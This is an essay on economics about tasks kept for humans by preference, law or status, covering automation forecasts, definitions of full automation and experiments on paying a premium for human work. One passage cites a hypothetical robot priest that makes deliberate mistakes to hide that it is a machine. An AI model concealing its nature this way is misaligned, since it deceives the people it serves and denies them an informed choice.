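# Tasks Reserved for Humans by Preference, Law or Status, and Whether They Limit Automation

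## What makes a task reserved for humans?

A reserved task is work that people, a law or a rule of membership assigns to humans, regardless of what machines can do. Concert pianists, judges and priests all do some of this work. Reserved tasks interest economists because most forecasts of automation start from what machines will be able to do, and ability alone does not determine who does the work. If people keep a lot of work for other reasons, forecasts of wages and growth may have to change, and so may the meaning of "full automation", which authors already define in different ways.

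Chess is the standard example of a task reserved for humans by preference. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov wondered whether tournaments, sponsors and press coverage would survive once the best player was a machine. He put his hopes in "centaur" chess, in which a person and a program play as a team, because he thought the pair would beat a program alone. The economist Daniel Susskind, who uses the episode to think about work in general, notes that Kasparov was wrong on both points. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess in about a day and then beat the best existing program over a hundred games without losing one, and it is now hard to say what a human partner would add. Meanwhile, chess between unaided people became more popular than it had been in decades.

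Chess programs are now far stronger than any human player. TechSpot puts Stockfish, a leading program, at a rating of about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best human player ever. On the standard rating formula, a player 800 points behind can expect about one point from a hundred games, though the comparison is rough because programs and people mostly play in separate pools. Yet as of early December 2026 two young grandmasters, Gukesh Dommaraju and Javokhir Sindarov, are playing for the world title in Geneva, even though an ordinary phone could find better moves than either of them. World Chess' *FIDE Quietly Changes Dates For Gukesh-Sindarov World Championship* (2026) puts the prize fund at $2.5 million, with $200,000 for each classical game won. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 6* (2026) reported that Sindarov led by two points after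 six games. Chess.com's membership, which was 100 million in December 2022, has reached 250 million, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026), though these totals count sign-ups and so overstate how many people play.

Susskind explains this by separating the outcome of a task from the process. The outcome of a chess game is a result and a list of moves, which machines easily produce better than people do. But spectators turned out to care about the process, in which a person sits at a board and works out the moves under pressure. In most purchases, the outcome matters more. Someone who hires an accountant may enjoy the conversation but mainly wants a correct tax return. Susskind warns that professionals who call their personal touch irreplaceable often confuse the traditional way of getting a result with the result the client wants. Sometimes, though, people do value the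 process itself. They find beauty in a thing because a human mind made it, or they admire somebody who pushes against human limits. A dying patient may want company from someone who feels their suffering as well as recognizing it.

### Tasks and jobs

Tournament rules ban chess engines during play, but professionals use them before the game to prepare openings and afterwards to find their mistakes. So machines already do much of a chess player's job, and a rule reserves the play itself for humans. Economists analyze tasks rather than whole jobs because one job can include both kinds of work.

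In an economic model, a task is a unit of work, such as checking an invoice or lifting a patient, that a firm could in principle give to a person or a machine. A job is a bundle of tasks. Modelers often arrange all the tasks in an economy along a line and ask at what point machines take over. To study real occupations, they use lists such as O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses O\*NET to estimate how much work it pays to automate.

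Jobs are harder to automate fully than individual tasks because they bundle several tasks together. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models a job as keeping its human holder as long as at least one of its core tasks still needs a person. If machines can do a random 90% of tasks, a job with one core task has a 10% chance of needing a human, while a job with ten has a chance of about 65%. A reserved task can preserve a job in the same way. A judge who only decides and signs, after software has read the filings and drafted the opinion, still counts as one judge in the statistics. Counting jobs can therefore overstate how much work people still do.

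### Three kinds of reservation

Some tasks are reserved by preference because buyers value having a human do the work, apart from the quality of the result. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, Adam Ozimek, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, uses music as an example. Hotels still hire pianists, though the player piano has existed for more than a century. Bars across the United States still pay bad bands to play live, though recordings of the greatest concerts cost almost nothing.

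A task is reserved by law when a statute, regulation or court rule requires a human to perform it, make the decision or sign. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), the economist Anton Korinek noted that current law requires politicians, lawmakers, judges and company officers to be natural persons. He adds that regulations reserve many medical and legal services for human doctors and lawyers, even where the professional becomes a "human veneer" who passes on a machine's advice. The client of such a lawyer may not care who does the work.

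A task is reserved by status when it counts as done only if the performer has a standing that only humans can hold. Korinek points out that adherents of many religions believe humans differ from everything else, for example by having a soul. On such a view, a machine that recites a liturgy without error still has not performed the rite.

The kinds differ in what would have to change before a machine could take over. For the hotel pianist, the guests' taste would have to change. For the company officer, a legislature would have to amend the statute, and for the priest, the faithful would have to revise their idea of what the rite is. Many real cases mix these kinds. Chess fans prefer to watch people, and the world championship is also a title for humans. The law reserves the role of judge for humans, but some people would add that a machine's verdict is no judgment at all, or that a human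 is morally required to decide, and such convictions can help keep a law in place.

### A test for reserved tasks

We can usually tell whether a task is reserved for humans by asking whether anything would be missing if a machine produced a result indistinguishable from the human one and everyone knew a machine had produced it.

If a machine prepared a tax return as well as a person, nothing would be missing. The economist Philip Trammell argues that a concert is different. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines robots that play live music as perfectly as people or, if the audience likes, as imperfectly. He argues that employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert, so the robots have supplied something else. If a machine served as a company officer, the firm might run as well as before, or better, and the only thing missing would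 be legal force.

The question needs both conditions. If the results are indistinguishable, nobody can answer "yes" merely because they expect the machine to do worse. Requiring that people know whether a human or a machine did the work rules out deception. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) describes a robot priest that understands people better than any human priest does and deliberately makes small mistakes to hide that it is a robot. A congregation might want a human priest and get this robot instead. Their preference would be real, but it could not protect jobs unless they had some way to find out.

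Actual markets rarely provide a clean test. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and ran its stores with fewer workers, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store. Imas reads this as demand for people. That may be right, but the company's chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and "great seats", and a fully automated café could also offer the ceramic cups and the seats. The Starbucks case lacks a comparison with a machine-run café that is just as quick and pleasant and whose customers know what they are getting.

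A "yes" also doesn't show how much someone would pay for a human. Korinek and Juelfs list two further conditions for such preferences to support employment: people must still prefer the human even when machines have an equal or better record, and they must have enough income to pay for the preference.

### Work that only looks reserved

People still do many tasks that aren't reserved for them. The obvious reason is that machines can't do them yet. Korinek lists several versions of this, such as when a job depends on know-how that nobody has written down, or when the machines exist but not in sufficient numbers. Distrust of machines can also keep a task with people without reserving it, and does so more often than it seems. A patient who insists on a human doctor because she thinks humans diagnose better holds a belief about outcomes, and a good enough track record for machines could change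 her mind. If she still wants a human after that, her preference reserves the task for humans.

Cost can also keep a task with humans. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* finds that going from partial to full automation of a task can cost orders of magnitude more than the partial automation did, so a firm may sensibly leave the rest of the task to its staff. That work is not reserved for humans, since the firm could automate it if the cost fell.

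Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, build the distinction into a growth model. One curve shows the share of tasks that machines can do as AI advances, and another shows the share that society chooses to let them do. The second curve can never be higher than the first, because society cannot automate tasks that machines cannot do. When it is lower, the gap represents tasks that machines could perform but people keep for themselves. The gap may close later, if machines become so much better than humans that leaving the work to humans is hard to defend, or it may never close.

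Comparative advantage is easy to mistake for reservation, because it too leaves people with work when machines are better at everything. Susskind illustrates it with Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were also the fastest knitter in the world, he should leave the knitting to others, because he would earn far more by spending that time on football. The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose a machine can review 100 contracts or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can review one contract or clean one room. In the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could review ten contracts, but the person could review only one. As long as machine time is scarce, people should do the cleaning.

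But nobody in this example minds who cleans the room. An hour of the cleaner's work replaces a tenth of a machine-hour, so the cleaner's pay cannot rise much above the price of that machine time, and it falls as machines get cheaper. Korinek and Juelfs add that trade theory, where the idea of comparative advantage comes from, takes the existence of workers as given and usually leaves out whether their wages cover the cost of keeping them alive. Korinek compares workers to horses, which lost most of their economic value to the combustion engine even though they kept a comparative advantage over people throughout. Trammell is more hopeful, writing that in the simplest models wages rise once machines can do everything, because humans still gain from trading with the machines' owners. Either way, the cleaner competes with the machine on price, and a pianist whose audience will not accept a robot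 is much better off because she does not.

### From "nostalgic jobs" to the "relational sector"

In 2022, Korinek and Juelfs gave this work an early name, "nostalgic jobs", in which people hire humans merely for being human although machines would be cheaper and better. Their examples were priests, judges and lawmakers. They raised the idea as an objection to their own forecast that labor could become economically redundant, but the name suggests that demand for such work may not last, since nostalgia tends to fade. They thought that insisting on an inferior human service might come to seem "brutish".

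Later terms are less disparaging. Ozimek calls what people pay for the "human touch". Trammell's "human-intrinsic" goods, from March 2026, are goods that by their nature include human labor, so the reservation lies in the definition of the product rather than in the buyer's sentiments. Soon afterwards Imas, in reply to Trammell among others, wrote of a "relational sector", meaning the part of the economy where human involvement is part of the value. This category is much broader. Imas includes nurses, teachers, childcare workers and hospitality staff, whereas Trammell's standard cases are musicians and athletes, and this difference explains some of their disagreement about how much such work will matter. Humans do much of nursing because machines cannot yet do it, and that work would fail the test above.

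Neither term has much room for the company officer whose signature only the law demands. "Reserved task" takes in that case as well.

### Three economic terms

Trammell and Imas argue largely about the *labor share*, the part of national income paid for human work. It is easy to confuse with wages, but it can fall while wages rise. If labor receives 60% of national income, and total wages then double while national income grows tenfold, the labor share drops to 12%.

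Whether that happens depends heavily on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. Trammell explains the mechanism with an imagined market that has only two soft drinks, Coke and 7Up. If the supply of 7Up grew without limit while the supply of Coke stayed fixed, drinkers would tire of extra 7Up, its price would eventually fall faster than its quantity rose, and a growing share of soda spending would go to Coke. This happens when the elasticity is below 1, and the scarce item then also limits the value of the total. When the elasticity is above 1, people readily switch to whatever is plentiful, and the scarce item's share of spending shrinks. Much of the dispute over reserved tasks is about whether the elasticity between human work, which is scarce like Coke, and machine output, which is plentiful like 7Up, is above or below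 1.

The *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol, is the rise in the relative price of services whose productivity grows slowly. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces vastly more. Musicians' pay has to roughly keep pace with pay elsewhere or they will leave for other work, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying them anyway, the sector with slower productivity growth takes a rising share of spending. Farming's productivity, by contrast, rose quickly, and its share of employment fell. By Imas's figures, it employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs under 2% today, although farms produce far more food.

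The Baumol effect raises labor's share of income only if machines stay out of the sector where productivity grows slowly. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines eventually take over every task. In that model, capital ends up with all the income, even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, because automation spreads faster than the Baumol effect can shift money toward the tasks people still do. A task permanently reserved for humans would violate the model's assumption that machines eventually take over everything, however capable they became.

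## Is full automation well defined?

Whether every task in an economy can be automated depends on how the tasks are described. If an orchestra's task is listed as "perform a concert with human players", no machine can ever do it, and full automation is impossible by definition. But loudspeakers have been doing the task for about a century if the same music is listed as "produce this sound".

Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel once accepted as a premise a forecast by AI researchers that puts the "full automation of labor" soon after 2100. In his later Forethought essay, Trammell writes that goods such as concerts are a reason to question that forecast, or even to rule it out from first principles. Whether he is right depends on exactly what the researchers predicted.

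### What AI researchers predicted

The forecast comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The researchers answered in October 2023, but the journal version appeared in October 2025.

The question about tasks defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the question about occupations, "full automation of labor" meant that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, respondents had to consider "feasibility, not adoption" and ignore aspects of the work "for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous". The example given was acceptance as a juror.

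Trammell's concert example doesn't undermine the question Grace and colleagues asked, because they told respondents to set aside any advantage that comes from being human. His objection is still a warning to anyone who uses the forecast. Even if the researchers are right about the date, people may still be working then, so an economist interested in wages can't treat it as the year when human work ends.

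The instruction is also unclear about whether respondents should drop whole tasks, since it only mentions ignoring *aspects* of them. Setting aside acceptance by the court still leaves much of a juror's work, such as listening to witnesses, judging who is lying and arguing with the other jurors. A machine that did all this well would count as an automated juror even if no court would seat it. Some believers would say that setting acceptance aside leaves hardly anything of a priest's task of hearing confession, so a respondent might sensibly drop that task.

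The combined answers, with those from two earlier surveys, give these dates:

| Milestone | 10% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2023 survey) | 50% chance (2022 survey) | 50% chance (2016 survey) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence (all tasks) | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labor (all occupations) | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

These dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second milestone should come no later than the first. Respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later, and the gap was wider in both earlier surveys.

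Reserved tasks do not seem to be the explanation, although a question about occupations may bring judges and priests to mind. Both questions came with the instruction to ignore human advantages. Most of these researchers also seem to have been thinking of work that is hard for machines, rather than work that people would refuse to hand over. Just before they dated full automation, they named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical occupations came up most often, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. The group that includes musicians and athletes came fifth, with 39, and the groups that include judges and clergy were not in the top five.

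Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. If the two milestones are the same event, the wording must be responsible. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and only the question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Wording strongly affects answers in this survey. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave answers that implied 34 years.

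An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds that some respondents may have taken the question about occupations to mean adoption, despite the instruction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the survey's full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a reading the survey ruled out. If specialists can read it that way, some respondents probably did too. Under that reading, tasks reserved for humans would matter again, because full automation could not occur while any jurors were still human.

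The answers are also three years old. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that AI experts had expected slower progress. He scored other forecasts, so we can't use his result to correct the date of 2116, but it is a reason not to rely on that date.

### Newer forecasts

Several newer forecasts set a threshold below 100%, which partly avoids the problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a survey from April and May 2026, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The definition allows the system to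 cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050.

That is three years later than the 2047 in the older survey, but it doesn't show that experts have become more cautious. The two surveys asked different people, the newer question leaves out physical work, and its date is conditional on AGI arriving this century.

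The 10% allowance is enough for a company officer who must sign a few documents in person, but not for occupations in which reserved tasks make up more than a tenth of the work. The definition covers every non-physical occupation, so, read literally, the clergy alone could prevent the definition of AGI from ever being met. In practice, the panelists decide whether it is met, and they would presumably not withhold that judgment because of one occupation.

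*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the survey, think AI will be capable of at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030. Five percent of US workers think the same about their own jobs. Someone could hold this view and still expect up to a fifth of their job to stay human for any reason, so the survey doesn't measure whether people expect tasks to be reserved for humans.

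Another way to avoid the problem is to pick a field where hardly anyone cares who does the work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* when a company would rather rely only on automated AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They expect this in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. Companies want AI research for its results, so this milestone can be reached in full even if people still prefer human performers at concerts. However, it doesn't measure automation in the rest of the economy.

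### Feasible and realized automation

Susskind defines AGI as machines that can perform all economically useful tasks more productively than people, but he also describes tasks that people would still do. These are consistent because his definition describes tasks by their outcomes and concerns what machines could do, not what they would do. People would keep some tasks because buyers care about the process, because some decisions seem to call for human moral judgment, or because machine time is worth more elsewhere.

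Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, draws the same line between "feasible" and "realized" automation and puts it into a growth model. For each type of work ω, the amount done is

X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where L is human labor and Q is compute, meaning computing resources. The number α is the compute needed to replace one unit of human work. If α is 50, then 50 units of compute do the work of one person-hour. If α is infinite, no amount of compute will do. Restrepo says that an economy has developed AGI when α is finite for every type of work.

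In this model, automation can remain incomplete even when every task can feasibly be automated. Suppose a unit of compute could produce $2 of output in some other use. A task with an α of 50 then costs $100 per person-hour to automate, so if people will do it for $30, it makes sense to let them. More computers need not change this, because in Restrepo's long run the price of compute settles at a fixed level instead of falling toward zero. Some work may therefore stay with people permanently.

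These people keep their work because they cost less than machines, so the work is not reserved for humans. Their pay, like the room cleaner's, can never exceed the cost of the machine time that would replace them. The gap in Korinek and Suh's model looks similar but comes from society's choice.

Restrepo represents the human touch as a high but finite α because he thinks enough compute can make up for its absence. In *Discussion*, a comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that this works for athletes, because human struggle and achievement are part of what makes sport valuable. It is hard to say what the compute equivalent of a sprinter would be. Restrepo's definition of AGI requires a finite α for all work, so it fails if even one task has no finite α.

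Thompson and colleagues propose a looser definition, under which machines only need to be able to do some set of tasks that is sufficient for output to grow without limit. Sprinters then no longer matter, provided that the economy can keep growing without more of them. But AGI now depends on the structure of the economy as well as on the machines. In their example economy, unlimited growth in any one task is enough for unlimited growth overall. Under a literal reading of their definition, this economy would have AGI as soon as computers could do a single task, which is surely too low a bar. The definition is better suited to asking whether growth still depends on people than whether machines can do everything.

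### The automated share in a takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, has to express automation as a percentage because he measures takeoff by the time between two levels of automation. Takeoff is the period in which AI progress or economic growth accelerates far beyond past rates. His median estimate is that about three years will pass between when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate 100%.

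Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. This includes much of a plumber's work, such as making sense of what he sees under the sink. AI can "readily" perform a task if organizations would profit from making the necessary changes and could finish them within a year by prioritizing them. Readily *automating* the task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. About half of the world's roughly $100 trillion output goes to labor, so automating 20% of the work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

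This definition has no special rule for reserved tasks, and it can be read in two ways. Davidson describes AGI as performing cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, so software that sentenced defendants as well as a judge does would seem to qualify. But no court could profitably reorganize around that software while the law requires a human judge, so the task would fail the "readily" condition. On this stricter reading, AI could never reach exactly 100% as long as any reserved cognitive task had some value in 2020.

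Davidson often writes "~100%", which leaves room for a small remainder. He also wants to know how fast AI's abilities will grow, and the reading based on ability fits that purpose better. His end point does not imply an economy without human workers. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a short mathematical guide to his model, can suggest otherwise because it refers to "a total automation of the economy", although the milestone covers only cognitive labor.

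### Three repairs

There are three main ways to repair the definition of full automation: exclude reserved tasks from the total, redescribe them by their function, or keep them and report a remainder. These options can be compared in a hypothetical economy with 100 equally weighted tasks, where eight are reserved for humans and machines do the other 92.

| Treatment of the eight reserved tasks | Reported automation | Missing from the figure |
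|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 92 of 92, or 100% | The work that people still do |
| Redescribe them by function | 100% if machines can match people at all eight functions, 97% if at five | Who actually does the work, and whether anyone would accept a machine |
| Keep them | 92 of 100, or 92% | Whether machines could do the other eight |

Excluding the reserved tasks makes 100% reachable and gives it a clear meaning, that machines do every task open to them. However, few people who read that an economy is "100% automated" would guess that humans still do 8% of the tasks. The figure can also rise without any improvement in the machines. Suppose machines do 82 tasks and people still do ten others that are open to machines. Automation is then 82 of 92, or 89%. If a legislature reserves those ten tasks for humans to prevent their automation, they drop out of the total and the figure rises to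 100%.

If tasks are described by function, the concert becomes "produce this sound" and the juror's work becomes "reach a verdict on the evidence". This measures what machines can do, which is close to what Grace and colleagues asked for when they told respondents to ignore the advantages of being human. If machines can perform all eight functions, automation is 100%, even though people still do all eight tasks and customers may insist that they do.

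The function is easy to choose for a tax return but difficult for a concert. Saying that a concert exists to fill a hall with sound leaves out part of what many listeners paid for. Saying that it exists to let an audience watch people do something difficult together includes that part, but it also requires human players, which brings back the original puzzle.

Keeping the reserved tasks gives 92% and a remainder of 8%. Of the three figures, only this one describes who does the work. It also gives the human-only share, f, which is the fraction of tasks that machines do not perform, here 0.08. The drawback is that full automation is impossible while any task is reserved, even if machines can do everything else. The remainder also needs an explanation, because a country whose machines cannot do the last eight tasks would have the same 92% figure. Better machines might raise that country's figure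 next year, while a country that reserves those tasks would need a change in law or taste.

The third figure also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If the list combined the eight reserved tasks into one entry, 92 of 93 tasks, or 99%, would be automated, even though the work itself hadn't changed. Weighting tasks by spending avoids this. If buyers spent 30% of their money on the eight tasks, f would be 0.30 however many entries the list had.

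Even spending weights go out of date, because the list of tasks changes. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI investment, automation and growth, uses a fixed set of tasks and lists this as a limitation, since new tasks could appear as automation proceeds. Davidson acknowledges the same problem. If people invented ten new tasks of equal weight and reserved them all for humans, the third figure would fall from 92% to 84%, although machines were doing as much as before. Under Davidson's weights, these tasks would not count, because they had no value in 2020.

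Describing tasks by function is good enough for forecasting what machines will be able to do, but not for forecasting employment. Questions about wages and the labor share require the third repair, because the other two leave out the work whose pay is in dispute.

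## How much will people pay for a human?

Someone can sincerely prefer a human pianist and still choose a machine because the pianist costs too much. Economists measure the strength of these preferences by *willingness to pay*, the highest price at which a person would still buy. People answer carelessly when their answers have no consequences, so a good experiment uses real money. The participant names her maximum, a computer draws a random price, and she buys at that price if it is below her maximum. Her answer affects whether she buys but doesn't change the price, so she does best by telling the truth.

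Most of the experiments described below concern art, writing and games. Their results seem to conflict, but much of the conflict disappears when we separate three kinds of evidence: blind judgments, where people don't know who made a work; ratings of labeled work; and purchases of labeled work, which matter most for employment.

### Exclusive art prints

Imas bases part of his case for a large relational sector on an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel. People bid on physical art prints that were described as made with more or less help from AI. Some prints were exclusive, with only one copy, and others had many. Exclusivity added 44% to the value of human-made work but only 21% to the value of AI-made work. Imas attributes the gap to people regarding anything AI helped to make as reproducible, however few copies supposedly exist.

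This is weaker evidence for a human premium than it sounds. The percentages show that exclusivity adds proportionally more value when a human made the print, but which print people would pay more for also depends on the starting prices. If people would pay $10 for a human-made print that comes in many copies and $12 for an AI-made one, the sole copies would be worth $14.40 and $14.52, so people would still pay more for the AI-made one.

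Imas also draws on earlier experiments about exclusivity in general. In *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, Imas and Madarász (2023) offered 118 people a T-shirt made for the study. In some sessions everyone could bid. In others the experimenter rolled a die and publicly barred part of the group. The median bid was $2.50 when everyone could bid and $5 among those still allowed to bid after others were barred. The average bid rose less, by nearly 50%.

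Imas writes that the median bid "nearly doubles" in a later experiment too, but the published effect is smaller. That experiment offered 100 people online a print of a painting by one of the researchers. Their median bid rose from $4 to $6 in the scenario where only 60 of them could buy. It nearly doubled, from $5 to $9, only among the 53% who bid more in that scenario.

Another experiment, with 446 people, helps explain the effect. Some participants learned that the others in their group wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their average bid rose 68 cents, from $3.67, as the number of others who might be shut out went from one to three. Participants who learned that the others wanted the print less did not raise their bids. People were apparently paying to have something that others wanted and couldn't get.

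None of these earlier experiments varied whether a person or a machine made the product, so the link to human work depends on the auctions with Mandel. Imas extends the argument to jobs such as teaching, nursing and therapy, but exclusivity fits those jobs poorly, since few patients value a nurse because other patients have to go without one. He also argues that people want a person's attention, memory and warmth as part of care. That is more plausible, but auctions of art prints can't test it.

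### A market for computer games

The most direct test of a human premium is in *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the experiment, 296 people each designed three small computer games, with an AI agent writing the code. They started each design from a plain black-and-white game, such as falling blocks, and improved it through three rounds of instructions. The designers then stated how much they would pay to play someone else's game for at least a minute instead of the plain game it came from, and that game's designer received the amount as a bonus.

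An AI model, rather than a person, designed some of the games on sale. It wrote a single paragraph of instructions, which the same coding agent carried out. Unlike the human designers, the AI couldn't test or revise its game. Customers still offered more on average for the AI-designed games ($0.47) than for the human-designed ones ($0.37). These sums are small, but $0.37 for about a minute is roughly twice the price per minute of an American cinema ticket.

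Conlon and Schwardmann also recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators, and 549 new customers to judge their games. The customers rated the professionals' games above the amateurs' but below the AI's, including for creativity, and again offered more for the AI's. Yet before reading the AI's idea for a game, the amateurs had expected customers to offer 9 cents more for their own, and the professionals had expected 17 cents more.

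This only shows that the AI made better games. To test whether customers preferred humans as such, Conlon and Schwardmann revealed each game's designer to some customers but not to others. Across all the studies, the AI's games led by 6.8 cents when customers didn't know the designer and by 6.0 cents when they did.

A little algebra shows what this implies. Suppose a customer's offer for a game is

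offer = v + h × p,

where v is what the game is worth to her as a game, p is the chance she gives to a person having designed it, and h is the premium she would pay for a human designer. When Conlon and Schwardmann asked customers without labels to guess, they gave the AI's games a 59% chance of being human and the human games a 58% chance. With p almost equal, h cancels out, and the 6.8 cents reflects the games alone. With labels, p is 1 for the human games and 0 for the AI's, so the AI's lead should shrink by h. It shrank by 0.8 cents.

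That estimate is imprecise. The reported p-value of 0.79 implies a 95% confidence interval for h of about −5 cents to +7 cents, and the top of that range is nearly a fifth of what a human-designed game fetched. So the experiment rules out a large human premium for these games, but not a modest one. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because customers correctly recalled the label for 93% of games. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer made no detectable difference.

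The label may have been too weak to bring out a preference. It accurately described the human games as the work of a participant "who worked with an AI", so customers were choosing between a person directing an AI and an AI on its own. No hand-coded games were on sale. The designers were also strangers to the customers. Conlon and Schwardmann say that familiarity between a maker and a customer might affect choices more than a label, and they doubt that their results apply to markets with stars, such as music and books. Familiarity is normal in therapy and much of nursing, so a null result for one-minute games should count for little there.

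### Labels lower ratings

Even if customers were indifferent to who designed their games, labels do affect how people judge other work. PsyPost reports that De Rooij's meta-analysis of experiments published between 2017 and 2024 found that people generally get less out of visual art when they know AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes several such results. In one study it cites, 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made. In an older study, readers preferred news articles they believed a journalist had written, even though the computer-written versions had scored higher for credibility when readers didn't know the source.

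People may prefer work labeled as human because they value the human's involvement or because they dislike the machine's. Yunhao Zhang and a colleague at MIT tried to tell these apart with advertising copy and campaign messages on subjects such as racism and exercise. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2023) reported that text by ChatGPT alone received the highest average satisfaction. According to MIT Sloan, people who knew the source rated human work more favorably but showed no aversion to AI work. If that holds elsewhere, a cheap machine product can sell well even to people who would rather have the human one.

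Even blind judgments can involve some beliefs about the maker. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people tend to credit the works they like to humans, whatever their real source. So someone who loves an unlabeled picture may already be enjoying it as a person's work, and the label "AI" then takes away some of that enjoyment. This did not happen with the games, where customers' guesses were the same for both kinds, but it could matter in a gallery.

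### Labels and real money

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But they did not actually have to pay, and experiments with real stakes give weaker support for the claim that people will pay more.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the same short story, written by ChatGPT, and told them either that a human had written it or that AI had. The AI label lowered people's assessments of the story, but did not change how long they spent reading it, how much they would pay to finish it or how much work they would do to finish it. Abel and Johnson report in Stuff (2025) that almost 40% said afterwards that they would have paid less for AI work.

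Lane, Pickard and Walker reached a similar conclusion from laboratory auctions of art in *No silver lining: Consumer indifference between human and AI production* (2025). In *Valuing AI Art* (2026), their plan for a larger online experiment, they predict that an AI label will lower bids for both art prints and mugs printed with haiku. The plan calls for 252 bidders per group, enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of about 58 pence per item.

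Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Goldberg and Lam of an online marketplace with over 3.2 million images from 62,000 producers. The marketplace sold only human-made images until December 2022, when it began allowing AI images if sellers labeled them. Sales rose, but the AI images crowded out human creators, even though the labels let buyers choose human-made images.

Labels can affect what people do with their money in other settings, however. In an experiment that PsyPost reports, people passing through an office lobby looked at a painting of disaster survivors and could then give part of their pay for the study to charity. Those who believed AI had made the painting felt less empathy and were less likely to give. The donations don't measure what people would pay for the painting, though. People gave because of the empathy it aroused, which the AI label had weakened.

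### Why the answers differ

The simplest reason that ratings show more dislike of AI than choices do is that people lose nothing by giving a low rating, so even a faint dislike can affect it. A customer who turns down the better game out of loyalty to human designers gets a worse minute of play, and a faint dislike may not be enough to justify that. Ratings also let people express their views on AI in general, which they may not be thinking about when they decide whether to finish a story.

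The premium for human work also depends on whether people compare it with AI work. C. Blaine Horton Jr. and colleagues found that people valued art labeled as AI-made 62% lower than art labeled as human-made, according to a Columbia Business School summary. Human-made work earned no such premium when AI was not mentioned. In *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues found a preference for human art among 102 people who had to choose between works, but not among 250 who used rating scales. A shop that displays both kinds side by side may therefore see more demand for the human version than a shop that sells only one kind.

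The value people place on human work also depends on how the human's part is described. In Horton's experiments, reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people valued work by a human and an AI together less than purely human work but more than purely AI work. Every "human" game in Conlon and Schwardmann's market was a joint work, so part of the premium may have been lost before customers saw a label.

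Finally, the products differ in ways that probably affect how much buyers care about who made them. A print hangs on a wall for years, its owner can tell visitors who made it, and a second copy makes the first less special, while a small game is over in a minute. No single percentage can therefore serve as the human premium in a forecast.

### When the premium is too small

Even a large premium may not keep a person in work. A buyer who fits Horton's 62% exactly would pay $100 for a portrait by a human painter and $38 for an equally attractive one by a machine. If the painter charges $70 and the machine's portrait costs $2, she would be $30 better off with the painter's ($100 minus $70) and $36 better off with the machine's ($38 minus $2), so she would buy the machine's.

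She would pay $62 extra for a portrait by a human, but the painter costs $68 extra. To win the sale, the painter would have to charge less than $64 in total. If the machine's portrait were also more attractive, by an amount worth $10 to her, that limit would fall to $54. A survey would count her as willing to pay more for human work, but no painter would earn anything from her.

Performers can spread their fee across an audience, which a therapist who sees one client at a time can't do. If a band charges $300 a night and 150 people come, each of them needs to value live players at only $2 more than a recording.

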